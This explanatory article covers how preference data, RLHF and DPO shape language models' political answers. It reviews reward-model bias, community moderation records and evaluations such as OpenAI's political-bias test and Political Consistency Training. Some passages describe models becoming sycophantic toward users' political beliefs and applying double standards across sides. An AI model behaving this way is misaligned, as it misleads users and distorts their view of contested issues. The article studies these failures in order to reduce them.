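# Training language models for political conversation on moderation records, quality nominations and Community Notes ratings

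## How preference data shapes what a model says about politics

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. A model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but no consistent way of answering. Developers then adjust it towards the kind of answer they want. Much of the data they use for this is preference data, meaning records of people judging one answer better than another. Preference data affects the tone, caution and length of the model's answers. When a user brings up abortion or immigration, it also affects which arguments the model presents and how it treats the user.

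The judges are usually crowd raters, who work outside any community and are paid per task by a company to compare or score model responses. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on learning from human feedback and found that almost all the work on modern language models relied on such workers. Many of those papers aimed for "high-quality" text with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is.

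Some online communities judge political argument every day for their own reasons. Moderators remove comments, members vote, and a few communities highlight the best contributions as examples. It is still unclear whether models trained on these judgments would discuss politics better than models trained on crowd ratings.

### From a comparison to a trained model

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, in which a judge has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Suppose the prompt is a question about whether rent control works. The model writes two answers, and a rater picks one. The record contains only the prompt, the winner and the loser, so it doesn't show whether the rater chose an answer because it was clearer or because it took their side of the issue. Kirk and colleagues point out that most studies don't let raters reject both answers.

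Pairs cover a tiny fraction of what a model might write, so developers train a reward model, which predicts from human judgments how good people would judge any response to be. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small final layer, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, connects those numbers to choices. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

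$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the rewards matters. Training sets the rewards so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, and a narrow majority therefore produces a small gap. The formula also carries an assumption that matters a good deal for politics. It treats each choice as a noisy reading of one scale that all judges share, so a disagreement between left and right enters the fit in the same way as a slip of the finger.

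Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward as a target. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. With no restraint, the model can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which they measure by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trained model $\pi$ maximises

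$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ the price of departing from it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same place without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read that equation backwards. If a reward determines the best model, then a model also implies a reward, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels out of every comparison. Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula and the language model itself can be fitted to the pairs, by minimising

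$$-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$$

over all the pairs, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the values of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the winner and the loser. Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less so, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the current model ranks the wrong way round.

### How 60% becomes 98%

If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B on a contested question, the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer, the exact solution puts the odds of A over B at $e^{0.41/0.1} = (0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to 1. The trained model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred B.

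Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general rule: if a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, the optimum gives that answer a weight of $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot p^{1/\beta}$. They put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1, so training in effect raises public opinion to the tenth or the hundredth power. With an indifferent starting model, the rule gives these frequencies for answer A:

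| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The reward model in the example matches the raters perfectly, and Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even a perfect reward model does not prevent the distortion. They call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse. Without the penalty, a 51% majority is enough to produce it. The penalty softens the effect by pulling the model towards the starting model, but the starting model's answers have no particular connection to how raters split. In the 60/40 example, a starting model that gave answer A only 10% of the time would still end up giving it about 87% of the time.

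For many questions, developers want this sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues observe that if half the population believes some misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half its replies. Sharpening can also correct for random error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for part of their work, and if much of that disagreement was noise, as they suggest, leaning towards the majority removes it.

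Contested political questions are different because the minority has not misread anything. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to give each answer, their rule produces a model that chooses a higher minimum wage in more than 99.99% of its replies. Someone reading one reply could not tell that 45% of respondents had chosen something else.

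In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how far real training amplifies a majority. They took Pew Research Center survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fall on opposite sides of the scale, and built training sets in which the Democratic answer won anywhere from none to all of the pairs, in steps of ten percentage points. They did the same for education and religion, using three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. After DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, the models overshot the majority's share of the data by 14 to 18 points on average, on questions that the training data had covered in different wording. The splits in that average ran from 60/40 to 90/10, so an average majority of 75% became roughly 90%. Under the rule above, it would be near 100%. The comparison is loose,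 because Liu and colleagues count the questions on which a model's top answer matches a group's, and a real training run need not reach the theoretical optimum.

In their other results, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy chosen answers and has no KL penalty, amplified majorities about as much as DPO did, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. The overshoot was smaller when training ended with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores a batch of sampled answers against one another, and in some runs it almost disappeared. On average, it also disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. On questions outside the training data, the models still leaned towards the majority, though mostly by less than the data did. For a current model that reasons before it replies, the 98% figure is a better guide to the direction of the effect than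 to its size.

A political lean can also be hard to remove. When Liu and colleagues started from a model that already favoured one party, DPO on evenly balanced pairs barely changed its lean, and returning it to neutral took a clear majority of pairs favouring the other side. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data did remove the lean. Smaller models also picked up a larger model's lean by training on its answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with no opinion questions in the data. Better political data added late in training may have to counteract a lot of earlier material.

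One response is to change the training algorithm and keep the same data. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts, so that developers can set the variety of a model's answers separately from its closeness to the starting model. At one setting the optimum reproduces the raters' split exactly, at least when the starting model is indifferent, although in practice quality drops before training reaches that point. When models responded 32 times to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online political quiz, this method produced a wider spread of stances than ordinary DPO. That represents the raters better, but it does little for an individual user, who asks about rent control and gets one answer. A model that argues for rent control six times in ten and against it four times in ten may represent the raters faithfully and still serve every user badly. The user needs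 an answer that people on both sides would recognise as good, and to learn to give one, a model needs labels that show which answers meet that standard.

### What would count as better data

A community signal is any judgment that a community makes for its own purposes. Three kinds are candidates for training data. Moderation records list what moderators removed, warned about or approved, and any rule they cited. Quality nominations are members' proposals to recognize a comment as an example of a good contribution. Bridging-based ratings rank items by approval from people who usually disagree, rather than by total approval. The best-known example is Community Notes, which lets X users add context to posts.

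Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) make the general case for such sources in *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*. They argue that crowd raters judge text outside any setting in which it would matter, while community members judge it where they will have to live with the result and already have ways of settling conflicts between values. The paper is a position paper and reports no trial. Whether a given community signal improves on crowd ratings depends on how it does on five tests.

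The test of *quality* is whether the label measures how good a contribution is or only whether the judge agrees with it. This is the most consequential of the five tests because training amplifies whichever one the label tracks. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens with sycophancy, a model's habit of endorsing what the user already believes. The belief may be only implied, as when someone asks "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?" Even light optimisation makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers the starting model might give to prompts that carry a false belief, those that go along with the user earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. The shift also depends on how unsure the starting model is, and a model that almost always corrects the user, whatever the user seems to think,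 barely changes. A forum upvote, like a crowd rating, can mean either "well argued" or "I'm with you". The best sign that a label measures quality is that people regularly award it to comments they disagree with.

*Representation* concerns whose preferences the judges represent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) follows the standard interpretation of preference labels as samples from a population's preferences, but leaves open which population a given set of labels comes from. The choice of population can reverse which answer a model usually gives. If 60% of the judges prefer answer A but 60% of the public would prefer B, a model trained on the judges' preferences gives A 98% of the time, while one trained on the public's would give it 2% of the time. A company can recruit crowd raters to fill quotas, but members of a political forum choose to join, and only some of them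 choose to vote or nominate.

Judgments of human comments may also fail to *transfer* to model answers. Communities judge what people write to one another in the middle of a thread, while a chatbot usually answers one stranger in private. Zent and colleagues cite evidence that what people want from an algorithm can differ from what they expect of a person in the same position. For example, a commenter who describes losing a job to a factory closure, or admits to having changed sides on gun control, may well earn a nomination for it, but the same sentences would be false coming from a language model. Preference pairs are also hard to build from comments, because each pair needs two responses to the same prompt, and a removed comment and a praised one are often replies to different things.

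The test of *manipulation* is how easily someone could skew the judgments. Amplification makes closely divided questions easy to manipulate. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and an indifferent starting model, a group that moves support for an answer from 48% to 52% moves the model's use of it from about 31% to about 69%. The threat can also come from inside the community. Community capture, the control of a community's judgments by a faction, its moderators or a coordinated group, can develop even if no one involved is thinking about language models.

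The last consideration is *acceptance* by the people who made these judgments. Kirk and colleagues note that when researchers train on social media data, its users "unknowingly become the 'raters'". Crowd raters have at least agreed to the task and the pay. Zent and colleagues call participation extractive when researchers take what they need from a group and give little back, and they want communities to help shape the work as partners. Consent also affects the data, because members who learn that their votes train a commercial chatbot may stop voting or start voting with the chatbot in mind. In either case, the votes would no longer measure what made them attractive as training data.

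## What crowd raters supply and what laboratories use now

Community signals have to improve on what developers already use. They relied on crowd ratings for years, but for political behaviour developers increasingly use a written rulebook and a language model that grades answers against it.

### The raters and their instructions

Most crowd raters in published research come from a few labour platforms. Kirk and colleagues found studies that hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI. Raters usually chose between two responses, but some studies asked them to rank four, or as many as nine. A ranking of nine contains 36 preference pairs, so one person's taste can enter the data dozens of times. Other studies collected scores on a fixed scale, written comments or corrected versions of the response.

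Researchers choose the criteria for raters, usually with goals other than politics in mind. They ask for coherence, usefulness or less toxic language, though Kirk and colleagues mention one study that aimed for ideological balance. OpenAI wanted InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to follow instructions, stay truthful and avoid being biased, toxic or otherwise harmful. These criteria don't determine which of two decent answers about immigration is better, so each rater has to decide, and the reward model then averages over raters who decided in different ways.

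Raters' politics can affect their labels. Sap and colleagues found in *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) that more conservative raters were less likely to mark anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to mark African American English as toxic. The study does not estimate this effect in preference data, where raters weigh toxicity along with other qualities.

### Which opinions reward models favour

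If the leak were large and one-sided, it should show up in reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. Elle paired each question with each of its possible answers, recorded the rewards, and converted them into shares using the Bradley-Terry formula extended to several options, which gives an answer with reward $r$ a share proportional to $e^r$. Elle then measured how far those shares were from the real answers of 60 demographic groups.

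The reward models came closest to the views of people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people on low incomes, and people who named their party as "Other", more closely than groups with more extreme ideologies. The models showed no simple left lean. All seven ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 among political parties. Elle also tried changing the prompt to steer the rewards towards particular groups, and found no evidence that this overcame the models' biases.

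Part of the pattern may be an artefact of the method. A reward model that barely distinguishes the answers gives each one a nearly equal share. Equal shares are closer to the distribution of answers in a group whose members disagree than to that of committed partisans who cluster at one end of the scale. A reward model with no political opinions would therefore also appear to disfavour ideologues.

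Fulay and colleagues ran a more direct test in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They compared the scores that reward models gave to matched left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic. Open reward models trained on ordinary preference data scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was wider in larger models. This comparison is more relevant to training because only the gap between rewards matters there.

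Crowd raters may not be the cause of the left lean. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models solely to prefer true statements to false ones, and those leaned left too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests another possible cause: a reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of its values.

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released all of its training data. They used another language model to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

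| Training stage | Documents examined | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Later pre-training, filtered for quality | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 to 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 to 1 |
| Preference data | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 to 1 |

The classifier makes mistakes (its macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three categories, was 71% on hand-labelled news), and the counts don't show whether the left-leaning text won its comparisons. But the dominant stance in the training data correlated at 0.90 with the model's stance across eight policy issues. The models' behaviour also suggests that much of the lean is in place before preference training begins, and replacing the raters would not change that part.

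The table also shows that the preference data contains little political material. About 6,700 documents, roughly 2% of the total, lean left or right. A few thousand good political pairs from a forum would be a large addition by comparison.

Those pairs would still have to train a reward model, explicit or implicit, and reward models can learn preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that surface features such as verbosity had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of trained reward models and −0.12 with those of people. The paper isn't about politics, but if a forum's nominated comments happen to be long, a reward model trained on them may likewise learn to reward length.

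### Paid panels with better sampling

Developers can partly fix the representation problem while still using paid raters. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers of 21 language models in live conversations. Its American and British samples are representative of their national populations, based on census data. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater, so researchers can see who preferred what or reweight the sample.

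The nine traits that Elle lists in PRISM's rater profile include religion, region and education but no party or ideology. With those traits alone, PRISM can show whether older and younger raters disagree about an answer on abortion, but not whether liberals and conservatives do. Elle compared the seven reward models with PRISM's participants as a whole and found agreement from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreement depended more on the choice of reward model than on the choice of demographic group.

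Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is much larger, with almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Despite the dataset's name, the annotators were recruited rather than drawn from an existing community. Before collecting the data, the researchers surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models.

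Better recruitment can't fix the flaw that finding reveals. If both responses express the same values, a rater with different values can't record them. Community Alignment therefore had the model write deliberately different responses for raters to compare. A political forum already has this variety because people who disagree wrote the comments.

### Written rules and model graders

OpenAI sets out its target for political answers in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the detailed style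 guidance but kept the default of approaching questions objectively. A user can explicitly ask for one side's case, but the model should not supply it merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

The principle predates the reorganisation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier version that already required models to default to objectivity and avoid steering users with an agenda. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone can adapt to hints from the user, but objectivity should change only on explicit instruction, so that any shift is visible. This is a direct rule against political sycophancy, which crowd ratings may reward.

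The rule comes from a narrow group of people. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and dozens of people have contributed text. The public can comment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company was asking where people disagreed with the new balance. Outsiders can therefore make suggestions about the rules, but OpenAI decides what to do with them.

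To check its models against the standard, the company built the test it describes in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic comes in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
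- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several deserve it;
- refusing to engage without good reason.

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, especially when they were liberal. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This estimate offers limited reassurance because politically slanted questions are rare and nearly all the responses counted are about something else.

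OpenAI wrote the standard, the reference answers and the grader's instructions, and trained the grader. The published method doesn't include asking liberals and conservatives outside the company to judge whether an answer treated them fairly.

Anthropic's public evaluation, also from 2025, pairs requests from opposite sides of a dispute and checks whether the model treats them comparably, by helping with both or declining both. The company has also said that it uses reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit written character traits, some of which concern political balance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. The two companies are still similar for the purpose of comparison with community data, because each writes down what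 a good political answer looks like and uses automated methods to pursue it.

Crowd ratings may still play a large part in training. OpenAI deliberately keeps the exact training recipe out of the Spec, so outsiders can't tell how much of its models' political behaviour comes from raters. But the company can now define and measure that behaviour without raters.

### Rewarding symmetry between left and right

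Political Consistency Training (PCT) shows how far a developer can get without human labels of political slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents PCT as a way to reduce what it calls covert political bias, which is hard to see in any single answer. In the paper's opening example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. Either reply might seem reasonable alone, but together they show a double standard.

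Phan and colleagues built 50 pairs of topics with similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model being tested writes arguments for and against each topic, and a second model grades them in two ways.

*Sentiment Consistency* compares the two answers in a pair. The grader looks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, and marks the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. *Helpfulness Consistency* grades each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Both scores are averages, expressed as percentages. A model that hedges about everything does well on Sentiment Consistency and badly on Helpfulness Consistency, while a model that writes propaganda for whoever asks does the reverse.

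The second name is misleading because the grader scores answers one at a time, so the average measures how helpful the model is, regardless of which side benefits. If the three grades count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that fully helps the left and refuses the right scores 50%, the same as a model that partly helps everyone. Only a score near 100% guarantees equal treatment.

For training, Phan and colleagues used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with about 500 prompts for each of the two goals. On the helpfulness prompts, the reward depends only on how substantively the model answers. On the sentiment prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro first writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer for the topic. It then places each new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, where 3 is the balanced midpoint. The reward is

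$$r = r_{\text{bias}}(b) \times r_{\text{help}}(h),$$

where $b$ is the position on that scale, $h$ is a grade for helpfulness, and $r_{\text{bias}}$ peaks at the midpoint. Multiplying the two stops the model from earning a high reward by sitting on the fence, since a perfectly balanced answer that says nothing useful gets little credit.

The table compares the trained model with several larger ones. The last column gives results on Anthropic's evaluation, where Phan and colleagues reported them.

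| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before PCT | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after PCT | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The lead in the first two columns is expected because Qwen3-14B was trained on the same list of techniques that the test measures. Phan and colleagues did use a different grader for the test, GPT-5.5, and the ranking of the models held with other graders. Anthropic's evaluation is better evidence because its prompts differ substantially from the training prompts. The score on that evaluation rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone achieved less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public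 system prompt on even-handedness, Sentiment Consistency rose but Helpfulness Consistency fell by about as much.

PCT teaches balance as defined by Gemini's answers. If Gemini writes a mild left-wing answer and a fierce right-wing one, the midpoint moves to the right, and the trained model moves with it. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the midpoint of an issue need not be the position on which people would agree. Symmetry also does not ensure that either side would recognise its own case in the answer, since an account of gun control, for example, can be halfway between two caricatures.

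### Where community judgments could still help

PCT needed roughly 1,000 prompts and a grader that anyone can rent. A forum's records take years to build up, so a developer who wants to use them has to show that they add something PCT lacks. One possible advantage is the quality of the graders.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three model graders with three human volunteers, who placed 100 responses on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.63, so they shared about 40% of their variance. The test was hard because the responses came from the condition in which the model graders agreed with one another least, and three volunteers from one laboratory don't represent the public. Even so, the correlation is low for a tool that developers might use to define balance.

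The errors may also run in a consistent direction. All the models that *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested on political stance softened strong judgments towards neutral. A grader that does this will pass some slanted answers as balanced. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found a different error in labels for political news. On partisan topics, model and human labels showed the same direction of link between an article's sentiment towards its topic and its perceived ideology, but models without extra training overstated its strength. Fine-tuning on human labels brought the estimates to the human scale.

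That last result suggests that developers could use community signals alongside other methods, to calibrate a grader or find where it makes mistakes. Phan and colleagues say they have not tested left-leaning and right-leaning reference answers written and labelled by people, and call this a promising direction. Political forums contain many arguments written by people who believe them, so reference answers drawn from them would be less likely to be caricatures.

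Written principles don't settle every hard case. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. OpenAI compares written principles to a constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs rulings to settle the messy ones. A moderation record that cites the rule behind each removal is a collection of such rulings. A developer could use it to test whether a grader applies a rule such as "be civil" to a heated argument about abortion the way experienced moderators do.

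## How communities produce moderation records and quality nominations

Most of the moderation records that researchers use come from Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits. Each subreddit has its own rules and volunteer moderators, who can remove posts and comments. Reddit reported that members created 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, and that moderators removed more than 81 million in the same period. Automated tools handled 68.6% of those removals.

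Automated tools produce most moderation records without anyone reading the comment and judging it. AutoModerator, the best known of these tools, flags or removes comments that match patterns the moderators have set, often single words, so a model trained on its removals would learn a list of banned words.

### What moderators see and what the log keeps

Human moderators often find the comments they decide on in the moderation queue, a list of items that members reported or filters caught. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, asked 110 moderators how they use it. The oldest version of the queue shows the comment, its author, its score and the number of reports, with very little of the surrounding conversation. A newer version adds excerpts from the thread and the author's history in the subreddit. Most moderators in the study still regularly leave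 the queue to read the conversation, look into the author or check what their colleagues have already done.

Moderators' decisions can depend on facts outside the comment. Suppose a member politely asks whether a recent election was fair, and a moderator removes the question after finding that the same person has pasted it into thirty threads. In a dataset of only comments and outcomes, this polite question is labelled as a violation.

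A subreddit can make its moderation log public by inviting an account named publicmodlogs, which republishes the moderators' actions. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) counts 5,685 removed comments, 3,374 approved comments and 902 bans in one collection of these logs, along with many housekeeping actions. The approvals are useful because they show that a person or program considered the comment and let it stand, whereas most comments stay up without any moderator having looked at them.

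Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from the public logs of 24 subreddits. Most are political or otherwise controversial, including r/moderatepolitics and r/socialism, so the records are close to what a developer would want. However, much of the material cannot be used as a judgment of individual comments. Bots took 44% of the actions, and almost 40% of the comments were in the log because a whole thread was under review. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments (16%) came with a reason that Alipour and colleagues could interpret.

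About one action in seven belonged to a dispute, in which two or more moderators, human or automated, made conflicting decisions about the same comment. Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of disputed actions involved a bot, but also that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Still, in the typical dispute, a bot removes a comment and a person puts it back. In one case, a filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren".

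A developer can correct for this by using only the last decision in each case, as Alipour and colleagues did, but that works only if somebody checks the bots' decisions. In the political subreddits, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", even when commenters were describing themselves, and human moderators rarely intervened. Those errors would go into the training data as final decisions.

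Human moderators who overruled another moderator had been in the job 51 days longer on average than the one they overruled. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as more experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. It may also reflect rank, since a new moderator might hesitate to overrule an established one who is wrong.

They also tested how well a language model could predict moderators' decisions from a comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The best of the six models, Llama 70B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on comments that had divided human moderators. Guessing would score about 0.5, because moderators ultimately removed half of the test comments. This complicates checking an automated grader against moderators' rulings, because when the two disagree, the grader may have misread the rule or the moderator may have known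 something that isn't in the comment.

### Recovering removed comments and the reasons

When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit blanks the text and discards all other public information except an identifying number. For *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert (2019) therefore saved comments as people posted them, between May 2016 and March 2017. They checked each comment again after 24 hours and looked up the removed ones in their own copy. This gave them 4.6 million removed comments. More than a million were replies to other removed comments, and such replies can disappear along with the comment above them, whatever they contain. After discarding those and filtering further, they had 2.8 million comments from 100 subreddits.

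Their dataset doesn't include reasons for the removals, so they inferred some. They trained a classifier on the removals from each of 100 subreddits, ran every classifier over the removed comments, and studied the comments that at least 85 of them would have removed. These fell under eight shared norms, most of them unsurprising, such as those against racist abuse and personal attacks. Two of the norms make the removals harder to use as political training data. Moderators widely removed criticism of moderators. They also removed opposing views on Donald Trump, which meant support for him in some subreddits and criticism of him in others.

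Chandrasekharan and Gilbert suggest that comments of this kind hurt the process of discussion. They may well be right, but even if the moderators have no political bias, the label still depends on which side the local majority takes. r/The_Donald, a forum for Trump's supporters, contributed the most removals to the dataset, 184,168. A developer who pooled the removals would be training partly on that forum's standards for acceptable comments.

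Even norms unrelated to politics vary between communities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) points out that some subreddits have explicitly chosen to allow things the shared norms forbid, such as vulgar comments. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used the same removals to estimate how strongly particular words and phrases predict removal in each community. In r/politics, "Russian" scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, against an average of 0.56 across subreddits, which a reader would not expect from any general rule about civility. The score was high because members were using the word to accuse each other of being Russian spies.

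Kim and colleagues also found that written rules were a poor guide to removals. ChatGPT predicted removals with an F1 score of 0.70 out of 1 when given only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A much smaller model trained on each subreddit's past removals reached 0.81. The rules did help in some subreddits, including r/conspiracy, where the score rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Newer models are stronger, but they still can't learn a criterion from rules that omit it. The best argument for using moderation records is that they contain information about a community's standards that its rulebook lacks. Some of that information, like the suspicion attached to "Russian" in 2016, is of no use to a chatbot today.

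In *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021) used moderators' replies to identify why comments were removed. They searched recent comments by moderators of the 100,000 most popular subreddits for replies that cited the broken rule by its number or exact words. Their dataset, NormVio, links about 20,000 removed comments to the rule and the preceding conversation. They had to leave out another 21,000, more than half of the removals they found, because the archive they used lacked the text.

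Moderators who publicly explain their removals may not be typical, although a pilot check found almost the same mix of violations when the rule had to be inferred. The bigger limitation is that only 55% of the removals in NormVio were for incivility or hate speech, and many of the rest were for problems such as spam and formatting. That leaves roughly 11,000 examples about how people treat each other, from communities on many subjects.

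### Turning a removal into a preference pair

A removal shows that moderators found a comment unacceptable, but it doesn't show which of the remaining comments are better. A careful summary of the evidence on gun control and a reply of "lol" can both stay up. A removal also doesn't supply the better response that a preference pair needs.

Park and colleagues matched each removed comment with up to two conversations that moderators had not removed, from the same post and of similar length. They did this to train classifiers, but a developer could take the kept comment as the winner and the removed one as the loser. The two comments may not share a prompt unless the developer uses only direct replies to the same comment, which would discard a lot of data. The winner might still be mediocre, because the only requirement is that moderators didn't remove it.

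Many of these pairs would also teach a modern chatbot very little. A model that would never write a string of slurs already ranks almost anything above one, so DPO would barely change it. The more useful removals are borderline, such as a well-informed reply with a sneer in it, but moderators are less reliable on those. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, among comments with a usable reason, trolling made up about 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones.

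Another option is to pair the removed comment with a rewrite that makes the same case within the rules. If a moderator removes "Only an idiot thinks rent control helps tenants," the rewrite might be "Rent control shrinks the supply of homes to rent, so it hurts tenants." Both versions take the same side, so the pair can't teach the model to prefer one side. But someone has to write the second version, and it's easy to change more than the tone. This rewrite adds a reason the original lacked, so the pair rewards argument as well as politeness. It would be better to collect several rewrites and have people who hold the view check that each one still makes their case.

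### Expert moderators against crowd raters

Paying crowd raters to say which comments need a moderator would be much easier than using deleted comments. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) compared crowd raters with experts on 225 comments from RegulationRoom, a civic discussion site with professional moderators, and r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit for debating opinions. Five experts, recruited from civic platforms, the r/ChangeMyView moderation team and academic research, rated every comment. Each comment was also rated by an average of between six and seven crowd raters, who had first completed tutorials. Moderation included helping someone improve a comment or bringing a discussion back to its topic, as well as policing.

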